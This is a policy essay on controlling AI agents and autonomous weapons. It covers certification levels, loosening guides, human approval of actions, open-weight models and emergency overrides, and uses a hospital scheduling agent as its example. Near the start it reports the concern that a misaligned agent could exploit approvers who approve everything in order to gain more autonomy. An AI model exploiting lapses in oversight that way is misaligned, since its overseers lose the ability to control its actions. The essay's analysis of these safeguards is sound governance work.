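Certification could also take a lot of work. In the tests that Feng and colleagues outline, an evaluator who starts with no user involvement needs five rounds to place an agent at the lowest level. Starting at the expected level saves some of this work. Weapons with interchangeable software would be even harder to certify. Mako describes a three-hour flight on Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft in which control passed among three companies' autonomy programs. A certificate for that aircraft would have to cover each program and the handovers between them.

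A certificate can overstate the human role, and it doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approvers may lose interest and approve everything, and that a misaligned agent might exploit this to gain more autonomy. An agent certified at the fourth level would then operate much like one at the fifth.

### Secure defaults and loosening guides

Many software companies publish a "hardening guide", a list of steps that make a product more secure after installation. Many customers never learn that it exists, so they leave the product insecure, and attackers can read the guide to find the weak points. CISA and its partners propose that vendors instead ship products in a secure state and publish a "loosening guide", which explains in plain language which settings customers can relax and what risk each change brings. They say senior executives at the customer should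 then weigh that risk against the business benefit.

An entry in the scheduling agent's guide might read: "Overnight mode lets the agent change appointments that no staff member has reviewed. In testing, it made a serious mistake about once in 2,000 changes. Do not use it for clinics where a delay could harm a patient." An executive can make a decision from this entry, but would get almost no help from a warning that autonomous modes "may produce unexpected results."

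The same agencies suggest repeated alerts while a product is in an unsafe state, like the chime for an unfastened seat belt. They also think that, ideally, a security setting shouldn't exist, because each one gives users more to think about. If a vendor can make a product safe without offering a choice, it should do so.

The cybersecurity model fits agents imperfectly. Requiring a second proof of identity at login is nearly always safer, so the secure default is obvious. With agents, the setting with the most human involvement may not be the safest, since Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the company's testers did. A loosening guide for an agent should therefore give measured error rates for every mode, including the one with the most human involvement.

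A vendor could also use the guide as a disclaimer and blame any customer who relaxed a setting. CISA and its partners object when software companies similarly blame a break-in on a customer who never turned on a security feature. They want the company to say whether the feature would have prevented the break-in and, if so, to consider making it the default.

### Should a person have to approve every action?

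Anthropic opposes rules that require a person to approve everything an agent does, because it expects them to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules based on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. It presents this as advice for now, while methods of measuring agents are still immature.

This position assumes that someone is watching or will get an alert, can recognise a mistake, and has time to stop it. In software development, a programmer can often recognise a mistake by running the code. Anthropic concedes that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance.

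The hospital's plan fails the first condition because nobody is watching at 3 a.m. A clerk who reads the list at 7 a.m. can repair some mistakes but can't prevent them. Anthropic's argument against approving every action therefore doesn't justify the overnight mode unless the hospital adds an alert and an on-call manager who can pause the agent.

Bode and Watts take nearly the opposite view about weapons. In the Center for War Studies' *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, they call on states to keep and strengthen "real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions. They also want limits on where and for how long these weapons operate, a ban on machine learning in their targeting functions, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

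Bode and Watts's proposal assumes that the operator has a working link and enough information and time to judge, though they recognise that these are often missing. In the full report, they write that sensor-based targeting may already make human control "more nominal than meaningful". They ask states to strengthen human assessment as well as keep it, because a quick click on a target that the machine has proposed wouldn't satisfy them.

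A law could require human approval and still result in very little assessment of each target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but an operator who spent only that long on each target could approve 720 in an hour and would probably check few of them properly.

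Wood (2026), an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a person can control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, people need to be in the first loop but not always in the second.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Before launch, a user who knows this can rule out some mistakes by keeping the weapon away from farms and building sites, scheduling it for night, when bulldozers are parked, and programming it to switch itself off after an hour. The user can also require several sensors to agree or upload a list of markings that the weapon must not attack.

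Wood's argument explicitly assumes that users act in good faith, understand the weapon's weaknesses and don't let it learn new behaviour in the field. It also depends on the battlefield staying roughly as the user expected, which is less likely on a long flight. According to Bode and Watts, loitering munitions for use against people can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours. Civilians may well enter the area during a six-hour flight. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats limits on the weapon, limits on its environment and human interaction during use as complementary. Human interaction lets an operator step in when circumstances no longer match the plan.

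Wood argues persuasively that an approval step does not guarantee human control, because an operator who merely defers to a computer's recommendations has handed over the decision, even if the operator presses the button. Wood calls this "will-offloading" and thinks it can leave a person with less control than someone who carefully planned an autonomous attack.

Wood's idea of control is too weak to serve as a safety standard. By Wood's account, someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun but uses it negligently. Evidence that a person controlled a weapon may help to decide who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the person took enough care.

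Wood agrees with Bode and Watts on limits of time and place, but they disagree about whether those limits can replace a person's judgment at the moment of attack. The answer plausibly depends on how much can change after someone activates the weapon, as it does in Horowitz's defence of Phalanx's automatic mode. Wood's argument is stronger when the weapon is a ship's defensive gun, while Bode and Watts's is stronger when it searches a town for hours.

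Wood's argument suits the hospital better than Anthropic's does. The agent works while nobody is watching, so control has to come mostly from limits set during the day, such as "fill empty slots only" and "outpatient clinics only". The conditions are also easier to meet than in war. No enemy is trying to deceive the agent or jam its connection, and the calendar changes in fairly predictable ways. Staff can reverse most mistakes in the morning, whereas a mistaken strike can't be reversed and hits people who never agreed to the risk.

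### Open-weight models and emergencies

Each instrument works only if someone can enforce it. That person may have no power over a downloaded model, or no time to act in an emergency.

| Instrument | If the deployer uses an open-weight model | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Locked ceiling | Fails if the deployer writes its own agent software | Holds, even if a higher mode would help |
| Second person's approval | Works if the deployer enforces it | Fails if nobody is available |
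| Expiry | Works if the agent's passwords expire | Works if the period is long enough |
| Change records | Work if systems outside the agent keep them | Work if logging is automatic |
| Testing at the ceiling | Covers only the version tested | Helps if done beforehand |
| Reports of use | The model's developer has little to report | Too late to help, but useful afterwards |
| Certificate | Works if other systems demand it | Covers only the certified configuration |
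| Loosening guide | Works as advice from whoever supplies the agent software | Helps only those who have already read it |

If the hospital builds its own agent on an open-weight model, no vendor can lock the mode or see what the agent does. The hospital still controls the booking system, so it can give the agent a password that works only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and permits only new bookings. The booking system can also log every change. These limits work with any model, but they protect patients only if the hospital chooses to use them. If a deployer is careless, a regulator would have to impose the limits on the booking system or on the hospital.

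In an emergency, the hospital may have good reason to exceed its own limits. Suppose a burst pipe closes a clinic at 2 a.m. and 180 patients have appointments there that morning. The agent could move all the appointments before the patients leave home, but its overnight mode doesn't allow this, and the manager who could approve a higher mode is asleep. The hospital could allow one on-call nurse to raise the setting immediately, for four hours only. The system would automatically alert the manager and log the change, and the manager would review the decision afterwards.

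This kind of override can become routine, so the hospital should count how often staff use it. Ten uses in a month would suggest that the normal limit is wrong or that staff are avoiding it. Military waivers can become routine too, and outsiders are less likely to see how often they are used. But a rule with no exceptions can also be dangerous, like the approval rule that in effect took Patriot out of the war in 2003.

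The override is also the strongest reason to test the agent at its highest setting. Without such a test, no one would know how it moves 180 patients at once until the nurse used the override at 2 a.m.
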